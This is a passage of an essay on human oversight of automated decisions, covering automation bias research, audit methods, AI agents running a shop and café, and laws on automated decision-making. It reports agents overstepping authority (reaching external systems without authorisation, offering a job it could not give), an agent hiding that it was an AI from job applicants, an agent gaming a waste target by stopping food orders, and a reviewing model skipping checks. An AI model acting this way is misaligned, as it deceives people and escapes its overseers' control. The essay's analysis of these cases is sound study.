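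Language models could make this harder, because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues offered 44 doctors in Pakistan ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw only correct recommendations scored 85%. The study shows that bad advice can mislead trained reviewers, but it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface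 and whether users have to answer for the result.

An institution can't solve the problem by having a second AI do the review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a small experiment in which one language model checked another's briefs before they went to a client. When the researchers told the reviewing model that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client.

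### When review helped

The best example of useful review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the risk to children when someone reports neglect or abuse. Hotline workers see the score and decide whether to investigate. For a while, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account, and they could look up the family's records.

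Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later compared four years of decisions in the same office with what the program would have done alone. They found that the program alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children who were investigated, and that workers reduced it to 9%. The smaller gap doesn't prove that each override was right, but in interviews the workers said that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the program couldn't know.

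Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer therefore helps most when she knows something relevant that the software doesn't, and least when she second-guesses a more accurate prediction made from the same file.

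The way software presents its advice also matters. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people over-rely on AI less often if they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. For example, software that refuses a claim because of the claimant's income could show the payslip it used, and a clerk could check the figure in seconds. She could verify much less from a list of 40 factors and their weights.

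Having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer takes about as long as having them decide without software, and they may dislike it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their over-reliance on the software. If an office lets its staff choose how to review, they might therefore choose a method that works badly.

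### Policies that take oversight for granted

Legislators often treat a human reviewer as a sufficient safeguard. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasize that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms, though nearly all of these policies assume they can.

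A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around by adding someone who approves everything. Green argues that giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions have overridden recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. None of the policies that call for "meaningful" review defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the system and not depend on it, but explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

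Green explains these failures by drawing on older research on automation. An agency usually buys software because it makes better predictions than the staff, and then asks the same staff to judge when those predictions are wrong. Making that judgment can be harder than making the prediction.

Green also thinks human oversight can do harm by making bad software look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's COMPAS score so long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have kept them from judges. The experiments on hybrid courts found that a nominal reviewer does reassure many people.

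He doesn't recommend simply removing the reviewers. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The agency would test the algorithm with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use it, and publish the results. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Until the agency has this evidence, he argues, everyone should assume that its human oversight doesn't work.

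The agency should bear the burden of proof, since it controls the software and claimants can't run the tests Green proposes. But his evidence is mostly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when the decision is made. Many benefit decisions depend on facts that a clerk can check immediately, so reviewers might do considerably better there than his survey suggests. Agencies could use his tests to find out.

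The testing would be a lot of work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that they classed as high-impact. He would have courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to do the work. One audit could cover many decisions, so its cost wouldn't rise with every claim. To address the problem Green describes, auditors would have to test both the software and the people who review its decisions. They would also have to retest the reviewers after a major update, because reviewers who have learned where one version fails may miss the mistakes of the next.

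### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who can't catch an institution's errors may still be blamed for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

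One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators trusted the light and made the accident worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Elish uses a few case histories to show how this happens, but they are too few to establish how often it does.

Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Both the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies were responsible for its use. The investigation seems to have been careless, but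 that doesn't excuse the people who gave detectives such an unreliable tool.

In the benefits office with two-minute reviews, the four reviewers each approve eight or nine wrong decisions a day, 35 in total. When a claimant complains, the file will have the name of the reviewer who approved the decision. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she had the time and information to catch the error. She was negligent if she had plenty of time and ignored a payslip in front of her. But if she had two minutes and the same database as the software, the complaint should go to the manager who designed the review.

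### Testing whether review works

The simplest check is to record how often reviewers overturn the software. An override rate near zero suggests that reviewers approve whatever the software produces, unless it is rarely wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend examining the overrides for bias, telling reviewers when they should override, and telling them afterward whether their decisions were right.

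Review can be useless even when the override rate looks normal. In the office with 1,000 decisions and 50 errors, a perfect reviewer would overturn 5% of decisions. A reviewer who overturned 5% at random would have the same rate, but she would catch two or three errors and make 47 or 48 new ones, leaving the office with about 95 errors.

Random audits can tell these two reviewers apart. An experienced official takes a sample of files, decides them without seeing what the software or the reviewer concluded, and compares the results. The sample has to include decisions that the reviewer approved, because any errors the reviewer missed will be among them. It should also include favourable decisions, which rarely lead to complaints even when they are wrong.

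Audits can also show when an office could safely stop reviewing some decisions. *Counting the Bandages* suggests requiring about 3/q clean audits in a row, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. For a 1% limit, that is 300 audits. If the true error rate were 1%, an auditor would find 300 correct files in a row only about 5% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence that the rate is lower. This assumes that the files are independent, and an auditor who checks 300 claims from people with one employer learns little about how the software treats people with two.

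A quicker method is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the scans that baggage screeners see, which also means screeners see weapons more often. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test can overstate how many real errors a reviewer catches. A benefits office could reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes found on appeal, provided that nobody's payments depend on the test.

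For serious decisions, such as stopping a family's only income, the institution can also require the reviewer to write down her reasons. Some agencies ask for reasons only when staff override the software, which makes agreeing with it easier. It would be better to require reasons for approving a serious adverse decision too, and to have the reviewer write them before she sees the software's recommendation. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Auditors can also compare written reasons with the file, though they would need to watch for reviewers who paste the same paragraph into every case or ask a language model to write it.

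## How AI agents have behaved when put in charge of a business

Michigan's fraud software made one kind of decision, but running a business means making many kinds over months and remembering the earlier ones. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents for safety, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. These businesses are small and nobody depends on what they sell, but they have real customers, and the shop and café have human employees.

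### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius could search the web and keep notes, but its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff acted as the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

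The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. When a customer questioned this, it said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for help with making harmful substances.

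On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it wrote that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that software can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

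Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a business that performed better than in the first. The agent now ran on newer models and had a customer database, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", since one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

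Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and tended to miss many of the same problems, which is a bad sign for any office that plans to have one agent check another.

People still approved every purchase in the second phase, and they often had to rescue the agents. Both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of theft, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the rate was well below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it that a colleague had won an election for chief executive, and the project's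 supervisors had to take back control. Anthropic also lent the agent to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

### Andon Market and the late employee

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired human staff, whom it can watch through security cameras. The staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

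The shop had not made a profit by August. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask who could come in. Luna also told an NBC reporter why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, which sells no tea. Moneywise reports that it emailed a correction within minutes, admitting that it tends to make up details under pressure. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate account that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

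In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, which the company believed was a first for an AI boss. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to TechFeed, which summarizes a report in The Decoder, Luna had written a staff handbook before the hiring that set a formal warning for three late arrivals without notice in 30 days and dismissal for further ones. Luna then lost track of the handbook and recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Andon Labs considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at remembering things for months and acting on them unprompted.

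*What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), Employment Practices Solutions' summary of Time magazine's report, states that Luna had told staff not to worry about being late. When an Andon Labs staff member asked it to find and reread the handbook, it advised a formal warning. The staff member replied that the employee had already had several warnings in person, and that he had asked the employee to think about whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal. Andon Labs called its own input a "leading question", and its staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

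A human raised the matter, supplied some of the evidence and approved the result, so the decision was not fully automated. The review was also a weak check, because Andon Labs was reviewing its own suggestion. The company gets more publicity from an AI boss that fires someone than from a human manager who uses software to do it, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop beyond marketing. But Andon Labs was open about its part, admitting in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) that it had to remind Luna to act.

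Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. That is likely, but someone whose manager has said not to worry about lateness should hear that the rule applies again before being fired for breaking it. The warnings given in person may have been enough notice, but it is hard to be sure, because The Next Web reported that Luna itself had been giving warnings and arranging extra training for months.

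### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. When the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Early coverage was favourable, including PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which appeared within weeks of the opening. But Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

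By November the agent running the café used a newer OpenAI model, but the café still made no profit, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14. Over the summer the agent had noticed that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, so it stopped ordering fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said people who came in for lunch were walking out and vowing never to return.

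The agent cut waste by failing to do much of what a café is meant to do. A benefits agency could have the same problem if it judged an agent by how much it reduced overpayments, because the agent could do well by refusing valid claims.

### Who could stop the agents and who paid for their mistakes

The table compares the three trials on four points that would matter in any institution.

| Question | Project Vend | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
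| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could stop the agent? | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Who paid for its mistakes? | Mainly the two companies | Mainly Andon Labs | Mainly Andon Labs |
| Did people know they were dealing with an AI? | Yes | Customers could read a sign; job applicants did not always know | Staff did; customers could see a phone for reaching the AI manager |
| What happened when someone complained? | Staff corrected the agent or took over | Two customers spent two weeks exchanging emails | The phone only repeated the opening hours |

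Andon Labs' founders told Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, that they monitor every interaction at the shop, and Moneywise reports that they approve significant purchases. According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, they say they would overrule Luna only if a decision was illegal or unethical. But they also prompted the dismissal, so their influence goes further than that.

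Luna has no money of its own to lose, although *On Running a Real Business*, a post in its name on the shop's blog, says that if the store fails, "it's my failure". Andon Labs signed the lease and covers the losses. It also employs the staff and guarantees their pay, whereas Delaware's proposed company could employ people in its own name. When it opened the shop, Andon Labs wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Fortune notes that the company added "For now" to that statement.

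Job applicants had less protection. Luna interviewed them by phone, sometimes for only five minutes, and didn't always say that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* shows that Andon Labs reported this problem itself. Applicants who didn't know Luna was an AI could hardly have consented to an AI manager. Ynet quotes workers who called having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

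The complaint came from John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital and tried to buy two mugs in June. Customers order by speaking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. The attendant couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. After two weeks of failed payment links and contradictory emails, the mugs arrived broken. The arrangement was a small example of Davies's accountability sink. A two-week delay would be much more serious for a benefits claimant who needed the money for that month's rent.

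### Agents that exceeded their authority

The agents in these trials had few ways to do serious harm, but other agents have had more. In 2026, AI developers' agents reached external systems without authorisation, including a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Next Web also mentions an agent that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

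An agency therefore can't rely on instructions to limit what an agent does. If an agent that handles parking permits has no reason to open medical records, its account shouldn't be able to open them. The OpenAI case also shows why someone should be able to halt a system before the public depends on it. A ministry that had already dismissed its caseworkers would find it much harder to switch its agents off.

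### What small trials can show about a public agency

Andon Market shows that an agent can write a rule and then fail to apply it, and the café shows that an agent can undermine an institution's purpose by pursuing a single target. Neither case shows how often such failures would happen. Andon Labs has one correct dismissal, and by the audit rule in *Counting the Bandages*, it would need hundreds in a row to show that Luna's errors were rare.

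The losses are also hard to interpret, because there was no similar shop with a human manager to compare them with. Many new shops lose money, and any manager would find it hard to cover a three-year lease in an expensive city. A benefits office might suit an agent better than a shop does, since it applies published rules and doesn't have to predict what people will buy. Project Vend supports this to some extent, because the agent improved when it had to follow procedures. But Anthropic's employees tricked the agent for fun, and people who want to defraud a benefits office have much more to gain.

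Close supervision makes the trials safer than most real institutions would be. A few founders can read everything one shop's agent does, but an agency that makes thousands of decisions a day can't review each one that closely. Andon Labs said in September that it would open its platform to other users, so evidence may soon come from businesses with less careful owners.

The dismissal also suggests a way to misuse an agent in government. Luna let 11 late arrivals pass without a record, and then a human asked it to look again at one employee. An official could ask an agent to recheck a particular claimant under a rule it had been ignoring for everyone. The file would show that the agent had applied the rule correctly and recommended stopping her benefit. An auditor would need to see who asked for the check, and how the agent treated other claimants who broke the same rule, to find out whether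 she had been singled out. Auditors would need the same kind of evidence to check the UAE's promise to keep agents away from decisions about livelihoods, since an official who approves such a recommendation formally makes the decision.

Falling income can also alert a shop's owner to bad decisions, a warning that agencies don't get. When the café stopped selling food, customers left and its income fell, so Andon Labs had a reason to notice. A claimant whom an agency wrongly refuses has nowhere else to go, and refusing her saves the agency money, so its accounts could keep improving while its decisions got worse.

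## Which decisions the law keeps for humans

A benefits agency doesn't lose customers when it decides badly, so claimants depend partly on the law to limit what it may automate. Few laws forbid automated decisions altogether. Most require a human for certain decisions, which vary by country.

### Decisions with serious effects

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An institution may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention,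 give their side and contest the decision.

The moral idea is close to Susienka's view that nobody's life should change seriously unless someone has considered them. But the word "solely" leaves the loophole Green described, in which an employee approves everything.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after seeing their SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank counted as the decider, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how the score worked.

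The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people below a certain score surely is, and one that refuses 60 might not be. The same reasoning could apply to the benefits office whose reviewers spend two minutes on each file. If they nearly always approve what the software proposes, a court might treat the proposal as the decision.

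Article 22 also works badly for decisions that give people what they want. Renewing a driving licence has a legal effect, so an office needs one of the article's exceptions to renew licences automatically. Similar rights don't always apply to public institutions. The United Arab Emirates' 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions, but it exempts government bodies.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a "digital omnibus" of changes to EU technology law. Regulators have strictly read the article's exception for decisions "necessary for a contract", so a bank that could easily use a human has trouble claiming that it must automate. The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let the bank automate the decision even if a human could have made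 it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, seems to have dropped the Commission's rewrite of Article 22. Its February draft deleted the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the draft's simplifications of the GDPR, and none concerns Article 22. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks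 finish, and the Commission's version could still return.

### Decisions that call for judgement

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, such as whether to waive a fee. It has a margin of assessment when it makes the final judgment on how a vague standard applies, as examiners do when they grade an essay.

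This fits the argument from self-rule, which objects to software only where a decision takes judgement.

The test in section 35a keeps fewer decisions for humans than it seems to. Deciding whether a claimant had good cause to miss an appointment takes judgement, but German courts usually review an office's reading of such terms in full. The office therefore has no margin of assessment in the technical sense, and section 35a, read literally, wouldn't keep the decision for a human. A separate rule for social benefits is even looser. It permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, though the office must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss.

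A calculation can also be free of discretion and wrong. Robodebt's averaging was both, so a ban on automating discretion wouldn't have stopped it.

German tax law lets tax offices assess returns automatically, but a taxpayer who writes in a special text box gives the office a reason to have an official look at the return. The taxpayer doesn't have to wait for a bad decision and then appeal. Other countries could copy this simple device. With such a box, a Michigan claimant could have explained that she had divided her payslips by two.

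### Systems that nobody can explain

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public bodies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It noted that the law requires public bodies to disclose the algorithm's main features, bars them from using sensitive data, and gives people an appeal that the body can't decide by algorithm alone. The Council added the condition that the body must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it was applied to them. So a public body can't base a decision solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

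Danaher's worry about opacity supports this rule, which also keeps people in charge of setting the rules. Caputo proposes something similar for American agencies. An agency would have to follow the procedure for amending a rule whenever a model update in effect changes the rule the model applies. It would also keep a record of each system's purpose, tests and versions. The proposal matters for agencies that rent a model, since the supplier may replace it without anyone in the agency deciding to change the policy.

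The French rule works less well for systems that are self-revising or opaque but not both. A formula that raises an income limit each month in line with average rents revises itself, but anyone can follow it. Nobody can explain in detail why a language model refused a claim, even if the model is no longer being trained and so doesn't revise itself. The duty to explain should still exclude the language model, but only if courts examine what produced the decision rather than accept the fluent reasons the model can write.

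France has had a much simpler rule for judges since 1978. A court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour can't rest on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. This would stop a judge from basing a sentence on a risk score like COMPAS, however well anyone could explain the score.

### Decisions with a high risk of harm

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised in 2025, sorts federal departments' systems into four levels by how much harm they could do. The department answers a questionnaire that determines the level. Effects range from brief and reversible at level one to permanent at level four. Systems at levels one and two can decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at levels three and four.

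Human attention is scarce, so it makes sense to use it where mistakes do the most damage. But the directive assigns a level to the whole system, and the same decision can harm some people more than others. A two-week delay in a payment is brief and reversible for most people, but someone whose rent is due on Friday may lose her flat. The directive also covers only the federal government, so provinces and private firms need their own rules.

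The EU's AI Act also bases its requirements on risk, but it gives humans a different role. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This usually means having a human on the loop. The article doesn't require a human to approve each refusal of a benefit, though Article 22 of the GDPR may. The Act's preamble goes further for courts, stating that final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble isn't binding in itself.

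Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending regulation adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, and the second is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

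The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as Robodebt's did. A government could therefore avoid the Act by using simpler software. Canada's directive applies to automated decisions whether or not the system counts as AI, so it doesn't have this gap.

The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out some decisions as serious as those it includes. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), an account of software for ranking households that need humanitarian aid, notes that the entry on essential benefits covers only public authorities and those acting for them. A charity deciding which families in its own programme get food falls outside that entry, even though its refusal affects a family just as a ministry's would.

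### Automation in exchange for a right to contest

The United Kingdom used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that mostly allow significant automated decisions, provided the institution tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a human step in. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so an institution should no longer be able to escape the safeguards by having an employee approve everything.

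The case for this approach is that people most need a way to get mistakes corrected. Having a human approve every decision in advance is expensive and, as the experiments on reviewers show, may catch few mistakes. If a human hears complaints instead, she spends her time on people who think something has gone wrong and can tell her what it was.

However, many people don't complain. Michigan reversed most of the fraud findings it reviewed, and none of those claimants had appealed. Some may not have received or understood the notice, and some may have assumed the computer was right. A right to contest would not have helped them. It also comes late for anyone whose payments stop before the hearing.

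People also need information to contest a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how the result would have changed if, say, her income had been different could be.

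Abiri argues that a credible second look would require, among other things, published timelines, access to the system for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the result. In Robodebt, winning an appeal helped only the person who had appealed. A law could require an institution that loses such a case to look for everyone else in the same position.

### Due process in the United States

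The American Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and courts have treated some public benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. The claimant must be able to speak in person and question opposing witnesses, and an impartial official must give reasons for the decision, based on the evidence at the hearing.

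Other benefits get less protection. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) requires courts to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. The Court ruled that the government could stop disability payments before a hearing, partly because decisions about disability rest on medical reports.

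This test treats a human hearing mainly as a way to avoid mistakes, so very accurate software would weaken the case for one. It also protects current recipients of a benefit more than first-time applicants, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have a property interest in a benefit they don't yet receive. Two mothers with the same income could therefore have different rights if the software stopped one's payments and rejected the other's application. Due process also binds only the state, so it doesn't help a customer whose bank closes her account.

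Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearings aren't designed to find mistakes in software. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing officer who checks a claimant's income against the file won't notice that the program applies the wrong limit. Citron wanted agencies to test the software, record which rules it applied, and make hearing officers explain how much they had relied on it.

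She and Ryan Calo later argued more broadly that Congress gives agencies power because they have expertise and can respond to particular circumstances. An agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified its power. According to Abiri, Calo and Citron also object that an agency can change its policy by adjusting a model, without the public comment that a new rule would need. Their argument is a good reason to stop an agency from automating blindly, but it has less force against an agency whose experts built the system and can show how it works.

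Federal agencies also follow guidance from the White House budget office. The current version, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10. It tells agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI", as Caputo notes, but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test and monitor these systems, train the staff who oversee them and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements, and claimants can't sue to enforce them. M-25-21 also dropped M-24-10's provision for letting people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable.

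In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone the federal securities regulator accuses of fraud has a right to a jury of ordinary people before paying a civil penalty. The Court relied on history and wasn't considering AI, but its ruling would stop the agency from using software to impose these penalties. The ruling wouldn't have helped the people Michigan accused of fraud, because the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases doesn't bind the states.

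California legislators have also tried to keep the decision to dismiss an employee for humans. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. In 2026 legislators proposed a ban on dismissals decided by AI alone, though its status and wording may have changed since. Such a ban is meant to protect people who could lose their income and health insurance on the same day. But it has the same weakness as the word "solely" in European law. Luna's dismissal of the San Francisco employee who had been late would comply because a human approved it, even though he had also suggested it.

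California's privacy regulator has a better definition of human involvement. Under its rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

### Systems that may grant but not refuse

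Several of these rules treat refusals more strictly than approvals. The EU's directive on data in policing and criminal justice restricts automated decisions with an "adverse legal effect", while Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't include the word "adverse". Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. The software can find straightforward applicants eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone.

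There is good reason to treat refusals and approvals differently. A wrong refusal usually hurts one person badly, while all taxpayers share the cost of a wrong approval. The person refused is also the one owed a justification, since people rarely ask why they were approved.

The rule protects people less well when approving one person's application can harm others. If software wrongly grants a gun licence or approves an unsafe nursing home, it endangers people other than the applicant. A wrong approval can also lead to an adverse decision later, if the agency discovers the mistake and demands its money back. An agency that automates approvals should therefore have to bear the cost of its own mistakes, unless the claimant misled it.

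Humanitarian aid has a version of the same rule. Nowak said at a conference in Dubai in August 2026 that software may build a queue of cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". In his design, the software ranks households by need, and a person makes the decisions and can overrule the ranking or ask why a household is ranked where it is. He accepts that somebody has to set priorities, because donors gave only $12 billion of the $47.4 billion that aid appeals requested in 2025, and he doubts that staff could set them by hand for so many people.

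When money is short, though, a low place in the queue can amount to a rejection. Suppose a charity has 10,000 households on its list and enough money for 2,900. If staff start at the top and approve most of the cases they see, the money will run out long before they reach household 6,000. That household gets nothing, even though no human has looked at its case or rejected it. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, the ranking itself counts as the decision.

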